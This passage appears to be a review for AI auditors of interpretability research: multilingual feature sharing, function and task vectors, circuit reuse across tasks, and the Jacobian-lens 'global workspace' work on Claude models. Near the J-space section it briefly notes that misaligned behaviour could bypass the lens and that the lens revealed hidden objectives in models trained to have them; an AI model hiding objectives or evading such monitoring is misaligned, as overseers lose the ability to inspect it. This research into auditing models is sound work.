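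| Qwen3-4B | Convergent | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Saturated: high sharing throughout | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Low sharing | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | Low sharing | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

Gemma shared by far the most features, but swaps disrupted it the most. In the 17 layers with more than 60% sharing, 16 of which were Gemma's, a swap changed the most likely next token 32.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% in layers with less than 15% sharing. This is partly because the Gemma swaps changed many more features, about 114 on average compared with 15. But the disruption per feature was slightly higher too, at 0.0138 compared with 0.0124, so Gemma's shared features were no more interchangeable than those of models that shared very few.

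The feature sharing in Gemma might also be partly an artefact. Bogdanov and Huang trained the dictionaries on standardised activations but gave them unstandardised ones in the main swap tests. If a few coordinates are always large, they could activate the same features whatever the text is about. Bogdanov and Huang repeated the test with standardised activations on one Gemma layer but got no valid swaps, so they couldn't check this.

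#### Training for similarity

The geometry-invariant SAE has to reconstruct activations, like an ordinary one, but its training adds a penalty for each activation i:

−log [ Σ_same exp(s_ij / 0.1) / Σ_all exp(s_ij / 0.1) ]

s_ij is the cosine similarity between the feature lists of activations i and j. The sum in the numerator covers other activations from the same maths problem, in any language and at any position, and the sum in the denominator covers all other activations in the batch. The penalty falls when activations from the same problem have similar features and those from different problems don't. This training changes only the dictionary, so it can't make the language model's own representations more shared.

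The new dictionary raised similarity (CKA) at nearly every layer, but it improved interchangeability, measured as disruption per shared feature, in only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest increases in similarity, yet its interchangeability improved in fewer than half of its layers. Gemma's similarity also rose considerably, but its interchangeability fell in every layer.

Dividing by the number of shared features makes some of the improvements look better than they are. In layers that originally had less than 15% sharing, the new dictionary raised average total disruption from 0.20 to 0.30, but disruption per feature fell slightly because the number of swapped features doubled. The improvement in layers with 15% to 60% sharing is more convincing, because total disruption fell from 0.43 to 0.25 even though each swap changed more features. Results also held in the two Qwen layers that Bogdanov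 and Huang retested with standardised activations, but reversed in three of the four Llama and Phi layers.

#### What the controls show

Bogdanov and Huang ran the controls on only seven layers, with both dictionaries, which gives 14 comparisons per control. The pass rate was 12 of 14 (86%) against different-problem donors and 13 of 14 (93%) against random values, or 89% overall. They produced the random values by shuffling the donor's own values among the shared features.

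The differences were often small. With the ordinary dictionary, the different-problem control passed in five of seven layers, and in those five the unrelated donor caused only 13% to 43% more disruption than the matching one. Much of what the shared features represent is therefore probably common to all the problems. The most consistently shared features follow the layout of a solution more than its mathematics. Bogdanov and Huang found that most of them responded to punctuation around the final answer, while others responded to the verb that introduces it, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish, or to the start of a reasoning step.

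An auditor can reasonably conclude from this that measuring overlap can't replace a swap test, and that a result for one model may not hold for another. There is moderate evidence that features shared near the end of a solution are interchangeable in the Qwen models, but the study doesn't justify assuming the same about features that represent the reasoning itself.

### Does another language change the English representations?

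Auditors may also want to reuse an English tool on a new model that has learned more languages. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compares 40 models of 310 million parameters each, trained either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. It compares English across separate models, so it doesn't test whether two languages are interchangeable within one model.

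They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. The position is x · u, where x is the vector for the concept and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from one end of the contrast to the other. They averaged the difference in position between an English-only model and a bilingual one, then subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starting points.

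The remaining difference was 0.014 for token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and 0.386 for activations in deeper layers. On average, it was largest in the middle layers. It persisted when the models saw the same amount of English or had the same total training, and when they learned from different English documents.

The ratio between 0.386 and 0.014 isn't very meaningful, because x · u grows with the length of x, which can differ between layers. But the peak in the middle layers remained after Mukherjee and colleagues equalised the lengths. Another measure, based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, gave a smaller difference for deeper activations (0.015) than for embeddings (0.029), so the deeper layers don't differ more on every measure.

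Before comparing the models, Mukherjee and colleagues rotated one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They report that the difference was 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to embeddings or to deeper activations. The two numbers had to match, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so the match isn't evidence that the result is robust to the choice of alignment. The basic finding doesn't depend on the rotation, since it comes from comparing how English concepts relate to one another inside each model.

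The study used only one training run for each bilingual condition and didn't measure what the models wrote. Its results give an auditor good reason to retest an English probe when a developer trains a new model on another language, even if the English word embeddings look much the same, but they don't show that the probe would fail.

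## Do models reuse the same components for different tasks?

An auditor's findings have to carry over between tasks as well as between languages. If a model uses the same features to add numbers in a maths exercise and in an invoice, an auditor who understands how it does the exercise already understands part of how it handles the invoice. Much less carries over if the two tasks share only attention heads, and those heads do different things in each. Researchers have found examples of both kinds of sharing.

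### An addition feature in journal citations

The clearest example of a shared operation is an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete "36+59=", the model estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out its last digit along another. On the last-digit path, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and pushes the model towards a sum ending in 5. It works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the one, so they couldn't have learned about this feature by asking.

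The feature was also active in text without a plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6. The feature was active where the model predicted that the new one would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rose by $8,970 a month, and in academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last two digits of that year come from the same sum as in the original prompt, although 59 appears nowhere in the citation.

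The feature's activity alone doesn't show that the model was adding, since the feature might respond to any context where a 5 is likely. Lindsey and colleagues therefore drew an attribution graph for the *Polymer* citation. The graph contained five features that they recognised from plain arithmetic, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

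They then suppressed the 6-and-9 feature. This had little direct effect on the next token, but it weakened the features for the sum enough to change the model's prediction. When they instead replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 rather than 1995, as expected, because 9 + 9 = 18. The replacement is the more convincing test because many kinds of damage could stop a model from writing 1995, but few would make it write 1998.

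This shows that the feature performs the same function in a sum and in a citation. For the two tables, the only evidence is that the feature was active and the arithmetic fits. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

### Separating a task from its input

Models must somehow represent which operation to perform. Researchers usually study this with prompts that show a task without naming it, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". Models can often infer from the examples that the next word should be "late", an ability called in-context learning. If a model represents "give the opposite" separately from "early", researchers should be able to extract that representation and use it with another word.

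Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this as follows:

1. They collected antonym prompts that the model completed correctly and recorded the output a_h of every attention head h at the last token. They averaged each head's output over the n prompts: ā_h = (1/n) Σ a_h. Each prompt asks about a different word, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
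2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short". The model could then no longer infer the task reliably.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average ā_h, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.16, for instance, that head's effect was 0.06.
4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over many tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
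5. They added up the antonym averages of the chosen heads to get the function vector: v = Σ ā_h.

Todd and colleagues gave the model a new word without examples and added the vector v to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only inputs that the model got right with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Adding the average of the whole activation at one layer, without selecting heads, gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5%.

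The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, even when it contradicted them. After a sentence that introduced a synonym, the antonym vector made GPT-J give an antonym 53% of the time, compared with 2% without it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it seems to start a procedure that later layers carry out rather than contain the answer itself.

Because step 4 averages over tasks, the same heads supply the function vector for every task. Only the heads' outputs differ between tasks, so the function vectors can differ too.

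Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the whole activation from a middle layer at the last token of a prompt with examples, and used this "task vector" to replace the corresponding activation in a prompt without examples. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), the hypothesis is that the model first works out a representation of the task and then applies it to the query. In the open model Pythia 12B, the task vector for naming the next letter of the alphabet gave 96% accuracy, compared with 76% for a normal prompt with examples and 15% without any. The task vector for naming the previous letter gave 24%, compared with 42% for a normal prompt with examples.

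It's still unclear what these vectors consist of. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it may be closer to a blended example than to an abstract instruction. The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output. For one task, its top ten heads included only two of the ten chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, although vectors from either set had some effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that a published list of "the task heads" is complete.

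### Where in the prompt the task vector forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 models do not simply build up a representation of a task gradually and keep it throughout the prompt. The researchers used prompts that marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They extracted activations from each of these formatting tokens and tested whether any of these activations could make the model perform the task without examples.

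The colon just before the answer usually worked, and it worked better after more examples. The other formatting tokens almost never did. But once the model had read at least one complete example, a linear classifier could use any of them to identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Accuracy stayed high among tasks that use the same kinds of words, so differences in vocabulary weren't the only explanation.

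So a probe can identify the model's task from tokens whose activations don't make the model do it. But when Li and colleagues copied the activation at the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, the model recovered some of its accuracy, so some usable information must be present earlier in the prompt.

A single task vector may also cover only part of a longer task. When each answer in a prompt combined different tasks on several words, the vector from the colon supported the first task, but accuracy fell sharply for the rest. The model formed representations of the later tasks at the commas between answers, although patching the commas alone didn't restore full performance. The antonym vector also differed slightly depending on whether finding antonyms was the whole task or only its first step.

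On two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate states that don't fit into one vector. They patched one token at one layer at a time, so they could also have missed a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

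For an auditor, the choice of token therefore matters more when intervening than when monitoring. A monitor that only has to recognise a simple task could read almost any token after the first example. An edit meant to prevent the task has to be applied at the token where the model is about to perform it, and may have to be repeated at every new step.

### Do instructions and examples use the same heads?

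People can also ask for antonyms directly. For the same set of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B could differ by a factor of four depending on the wording of the prompt. The model might be using a different mechanism for each kind of prompt, or the same one with varying success.

Early evidence suggested that models use different mechanisms for instructions and examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the function vector method to instructions, and the attention heads it selected mostly differed from those it selects for examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for task heads in another way, by applying the logit lens to each attention head's output and checking whether the resulting words described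 the task. One head's output gave "cities" for a prompt about the capital of Japan, and another's gave "opposite" for antonyms.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for one style of prompt if, in at least 10% of those prompts, its top ten words include at least one that describes the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples for the same task shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads across 17 tasks. The threshold is lenient, so this doesn't mean that 73% of the heads describe the task in any particular pair of prompts.

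Patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same job. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over instruction prompts, amplified them, and inserted them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". This raised the model's accuracy at naming the capital, and outputs from example prompts had a similar effect. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency had a much smaller effect, although that task uses some of the same heads. Across the 17 tasks, the patches recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so for some tasks most of the mechanism must be outside these heads.

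These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two methods select heads by different criteria. A model can have some task representations that depend on the style of the prompt and others that don't.

The same attention head can produce different outputs in different tasks. One head produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Another produces "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. An auditor who knows only that a head is active can't tell which output it is contributing.

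Lexical task heads had stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying those outputs corrected its answers to some of the prompts it had failed. A detector calibrated on clearly worded requests might therefore miss the same task in a badly worded one, even though the model uses the same heads for both.

### Does overlap between circuits mean a shared method?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared whole circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, Susan gives a drink to Mary and the model has to supply the name "Mary". In the other, called Colored Objects, the model has to give the colour of one item in a list of coloured items. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words in the prompt. Most of the heads that copied the name also copied the colour, though their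 relative importance differed between the tasks. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence that components are generic and that models reuse them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object to how researchers interpret such overlaps. They put the overlap between Merullo and colleagues' circuits at 78% of the attention heads, and mention similar findings for continuing sequences and editing strings. They argue that a high overlap score could mean either that both tasks use the same method or that the model needs the shared components for everything. To tell these apart, researchers also have to compare unrelated tasks.

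Li and Subramani did this for six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

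They asked whether a task's circuit was consistent, meaning that the same components recurred from prompt to prompt, and whether it was specific to that task. For specificity, they deleted circuits by setting the outputs of their components to zero. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when they delete task B's circuit, then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

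Suppose that deleting the addition circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and deleting another task's circuit lowers it by 59 points on average. The gap is then 1 point. The addition circuit matters for addition, but hardly more than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and once with individual feed-forward neurons. They estimated contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

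| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (EAP-IG, RelP) | Average specificity gap in points (EAP-IG, RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific, while those made of neurons were specific but had few neurons in common across the prompts of a task. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusion. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which sparse autoencoder features were tested, circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

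The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the method could therefore alter the resulting circuit more than changing the task.

#### How far the objection reaches

Part of the result follows from the size of the units. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of feed-forward blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Each circuit contains the top 10% of the model's 234 components, or about 23, and only 26 of the 234 are feed-forward blocks. Any two circuits that each include more than 20 of those 26 blocks must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks are. Deleting that many blocks would also damage almost anything the model does. RelP selects more attention heads, and its circuits were somewhat more specific to their tasks.

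This problem affects Merullo and colleagues' result less because the 78% counts attention heads and they also examined what the heads do. Heads that copy a name in one task and a colour in the other are better evidence of a shared method than a percentage is. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of Li and Subramani's circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were attention heads. One of the three mainly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Heads like these could raise the overlap between any two tasks.

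Addition was the only task with clearly separate components. When Li and Subramani compared the addition circuit with another task's circuit and deleted the components found only in the addition circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, deleting the components found only in one task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on that task.

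The Haiku result also fits the finding that features are specific. A feature that helps with both a sum and a citation is specific to one operation, adding numbers, even though it works across different kinds of text. None of the other tasks in this comparison involves that operation. Swapping the Haiku feature changed the answer in a way the researchers could calculate in advance, whereas Li and Subramani's deletions show only that a task got worse.

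Their models are small and their tasks need only short answers, so larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific. They acknowledge that broad reuse may be a real property of models rather than a fault of the methods. Either way, overlap between two circuits isn't enough to show that an explanation of one task applies to the other.

### The same head in a different context

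A feature with one clear function can still have different effects in different contexts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "4 + 5" normally lead the model to output "9". When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", other features indicate that more steps follow, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (October 2026) studied how context affects attention heads. Each prompt listed three numbered facts about whether an arrow leads from one invented place to another, and asked whether the arrow in Fact 1 or in Fact 2 was present. The task could change while the facts stayed the same.

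Researchers made a task vector by taking the average activations for questions about Fact 2 and subtracting those for questions about Fact 1. They computed it only from prompts in which both questions had the same answer, so the vector couldn't simply represent "true" or "false". When they added it at an early layer while the prompt still asked about Fact 1, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B both answered about Fact 2. Across edits in both directions, the answer switched in all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers and stayed the same in all 512 where they had the same answer, while random edits changed no answers.

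The same edit changed which facts particular heads responded to. Mohapatra and Bassett altered each of three facts, measured how much a head's output changed, and expressed each change as a share of the head's response to all three. The share for Fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points for two heads in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 for two heads in Qwen. A label such as "reads Fact 1" would have been correct before the edit and wrong after it. A more general label, such as "carries the requested fact", might have fitted both times, so some apparent changes of role may come from describing the role too narrowly.

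That explanation works less well for their other measurement, in which they gave a head a fixed push and recorded how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open model, one later head responded more than twice as strongly when the question was whether a direct arrow existed rather than a two-step path. The facts and the size of the push stayed the same, so the difference came from how the rest of the model processed the push.

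How much the task context mattered varied between models. Mohapatra and Bassett used measurements from the same prompt to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Using measurements from the matching task context instead of an average over both contexts reduced the squared error by 54% in Gemma but only 5% in Qwen. Neither head controlled the answer alone, since restoring one to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect.

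These questions are artificial and have only two possible answers, and the measurements haven't been tried on new prompts without recalibration. They still give an auditor reason to repeat an intervention on each task where its result matters, because suppressing the same head could have little effect on one task and a large effect on another.

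## Is there a common internal format that many tasks read from?

Tasks could share a format for intermediate results even though the same attention head can do different jobs in different tasks. If a model always wrote "France" into its activations in one standard way, the components that look up capitals, currencies and continents could all read it, and no task would need its own copy. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim to have found such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. It consists of a small set of representations, each linked to a word that the model could say. They argue that the model uses this set to report what it is processing, to work through problems without writing anything down, and to supply inputs to many operations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory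 of conscious access, though they take no position on whether the models experience anything.

The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs one operation in several kinds of text. The broader claim here is that one representation of France can serve as the input to many operations. If that's right, an auditor could use a single tool to see the model's intermediate conclusions on many tasks.

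### How the Jacobian lens works

The tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector d to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t. The later layers carry this change forward, and the final residual stream at the same token or a later one, t′, changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · d

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Multiplying the result by the output vocabulary matrix W_U gives the change in the score of every word the model could produce.

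These slopes depend on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The prompts were passages of 128 tokens that resembled the model's training text. In practice, the researchers usually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. The result is one matrix per layer, and they read an activation h with

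lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. For example, when the model is asked how many legs an animal has, pushing the activation in a direction that represents spiders might raise the score of "8" by 2 and the score of "spider" by 0.5. If only one prompt in 100 is about counting legs, and the push raises "8" only in that prompt but raises "spider" by 0.5 in all of them, the average effects are 0.02 on "8" and 0.5 on "spider". The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", even when the model is about to answer "8". Including later tokens also helps, because the model might not mention spiders until several words later.

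The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, tends to skip such intermediate steps. On one prompt with the answer "red", it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 100 is the last layer, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". But because the J-lens averages effects across contexts, it misses a direction that promotes a word in half of them and suppresses it in the other half, since the effects cancel.

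### What belongs to the J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector v_i, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough lens vectors could match any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be written as

Σ c_i v_i, with every c_i ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

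They usually set k to 25 or less. To split an activation, they search for the closest such combination and treat the remainder as the part outside the J-space.

More than one combination of lens vectors can fit the same activation. Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0) for "big", (0, 1) for "animal" and (0.7, 0.7) for "elephant". The activation (1.4, 1.4) can then be written as either twice "elephant" or an equal mixture of "big" and "animal". The list of active concepts that an auditor gets from such a decomposition therefore depends partly on which combination the search algorithm picks.

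The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, adding another lens vector after about 25 typically improved the match no more than adding a random direction did. Together, these vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space. Similarly, at most about 15% of the sparse autoencoder features in any layer were closely aligned with a few lens vectors and did not simply promote the next token. Many of the other features tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

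### One edit, many questions

To test whether different operations read the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. If V holds the lens vectors for France and China, and c holds the amounts of each in the activation h, the edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of France and none of China would end up with none of France and 5 of China, and everything else would stay the same.

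The researchers applied the same edit to prompts that asked for different facts about France, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. In its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic adds that the currency changed to the yuan. The result shows that a single direction can control all of these answers. Anthropic also argues that the questions must all draw on one representation of the country, since editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every token and across a band of layers, where it could have changed several copies that all resembled the same lens vector.

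The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, some of the time for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials for number words. The evidence that many operations read one format is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

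Swaps mostly failed when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number tokens.

But numbers can be in the J-space. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, Sonnet 4.5 answered 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model used the inserted number as the input to the next step. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

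#### Is the J-space special?

A direction outside the J-space might have worked just as well in these tests. To check, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar to asking how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. They estimated the representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracting the average across all the concepts. They then split each estimate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically explained only 10% to 15% of the estimate's variance.

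| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the estimate | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This is better evidence than a similar result for questions about what the model is thinking of. The lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so those directions were already likely to affect its answers to those questions.

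The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap. This suggests that the swaps didn't work only because the lens vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", since both swaps should then have worked at the same depth.

The model's weights also seem to favour the J-space. In the middle layers, feed-forward layers amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this is probably due to how the lens is built, since the Jacobian includes the slopes of all the later layers and so favours directions to which they respond strongly. An experiment on attention heads is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, planted one, and asked what it was. When they turned off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay lens vectors between tokens, the rate of correct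 reports fell from 54% to 9%. It didn't fall when they turned off random heads in the same layers. They note that function vectors also travel through a small number of heads at similar depths.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the words that the unedited model was most likely to output next, so that the edit wouldn't simply block the answer.

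Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding an answer in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero at the strongest setting. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets dropped well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unedited model.

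The edit harmed performance on the questions with an intermediate step, which have very short answers, and maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This suggests that the harm doesn't come mainly from errors accumulating in long answers. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

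Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. This distinction is hard to apply in advance. For example, exam questions and trivia both require knowledge of facts, but only performance on trivia dropped. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

The same information can also be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains to break it at the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The results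 were consistent across 11 passages.

An auditor therefore can't treat a concept's absence from the lens as evidence that the model isn't using it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, although the lens revealed signs of hidden objectives in models trained to have them.

### Where the format holds

The J-space has these properties only between about layer 38 and layer 92 on the 100-point scale. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next token. In between, the same words tend to stay at the top of the readout over several tokens.

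The lower boundary could be an artefact, because the average Jacobian may be unreliable for layers so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change near layer 38 without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation changed gradually as they altered the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something does seem to change at that depth, but this doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

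### Does the format work across languages?

In the most direct of the paper's several tests involving more than one language, Sonnet 4.5 answered a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "小" (small). The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from "大" (big) to "长" (long).

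Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English here. The swap shows that directions labelled with English words affect a Chinese answer. But as with the logit lens, "big" may only be the nearest label for a language-neutral concept.

A second test used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said that the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the language, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so its presence didn't show which tasks depended on it. The model may have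 kept writing in Spanish by attending directly to the passage, if the edit didn't affect the passage's tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the weights of three transcoder features. The input side of one feature responded to "water", "água" and "eau", and to common French words such as "avec", while its output side promoted "eau". The other two features, for love and for games, had the same structure. This resembles the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a meaning combine with features for a language to produce a word. The drop in translation scores after suppression is also consistent with this structure, though suppression hurt many other tasks too.

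These results make it plausible that the format works across languages, but the evidence is limited. The researchers didn't repeat the France–China swap with questions in other languages, so they didn't test whether operations in Swahili or Arabic read the same representation as those in English.

### Concepts without a token of their own

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. It shows "black" for blackmail and "phot" for photosynthesis. As with the logit lens, this could make the model seem to rely on English more than it does, because fewer words in languages such as Arabic have their own token.

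Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages where it would naturally come next, then adjusted the average to emphasise what distinguished that word from the rest. Using the templates to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens couldn't do. Unlike the ordinary lens, the template lens worked about as well for concepts of up to four tokens as for single-token ones. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the model's answer. Building templates for Arabic words could show how much the vocabulary biases the readouts towards English.

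Even a readable list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or three separate ones. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts, and don't know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

### Outside assessments

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory behind the paper, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space makes information available to the rest of the network for flexible use, as their theory requires of a workspace. But they also list differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated units, since its directions use the same neurons as everything else. A transformer also lacks the brain's recurrent loops, which sustain a representation over time, though they think its successive layers may partly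 compensate.

They also questioned its capacity, because 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suspected that many of the 25 were redundant, and further tests by Gurnee and colleagues support this. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. So an auditor who sees 25 words in a readout may be looking at one or two ideas.

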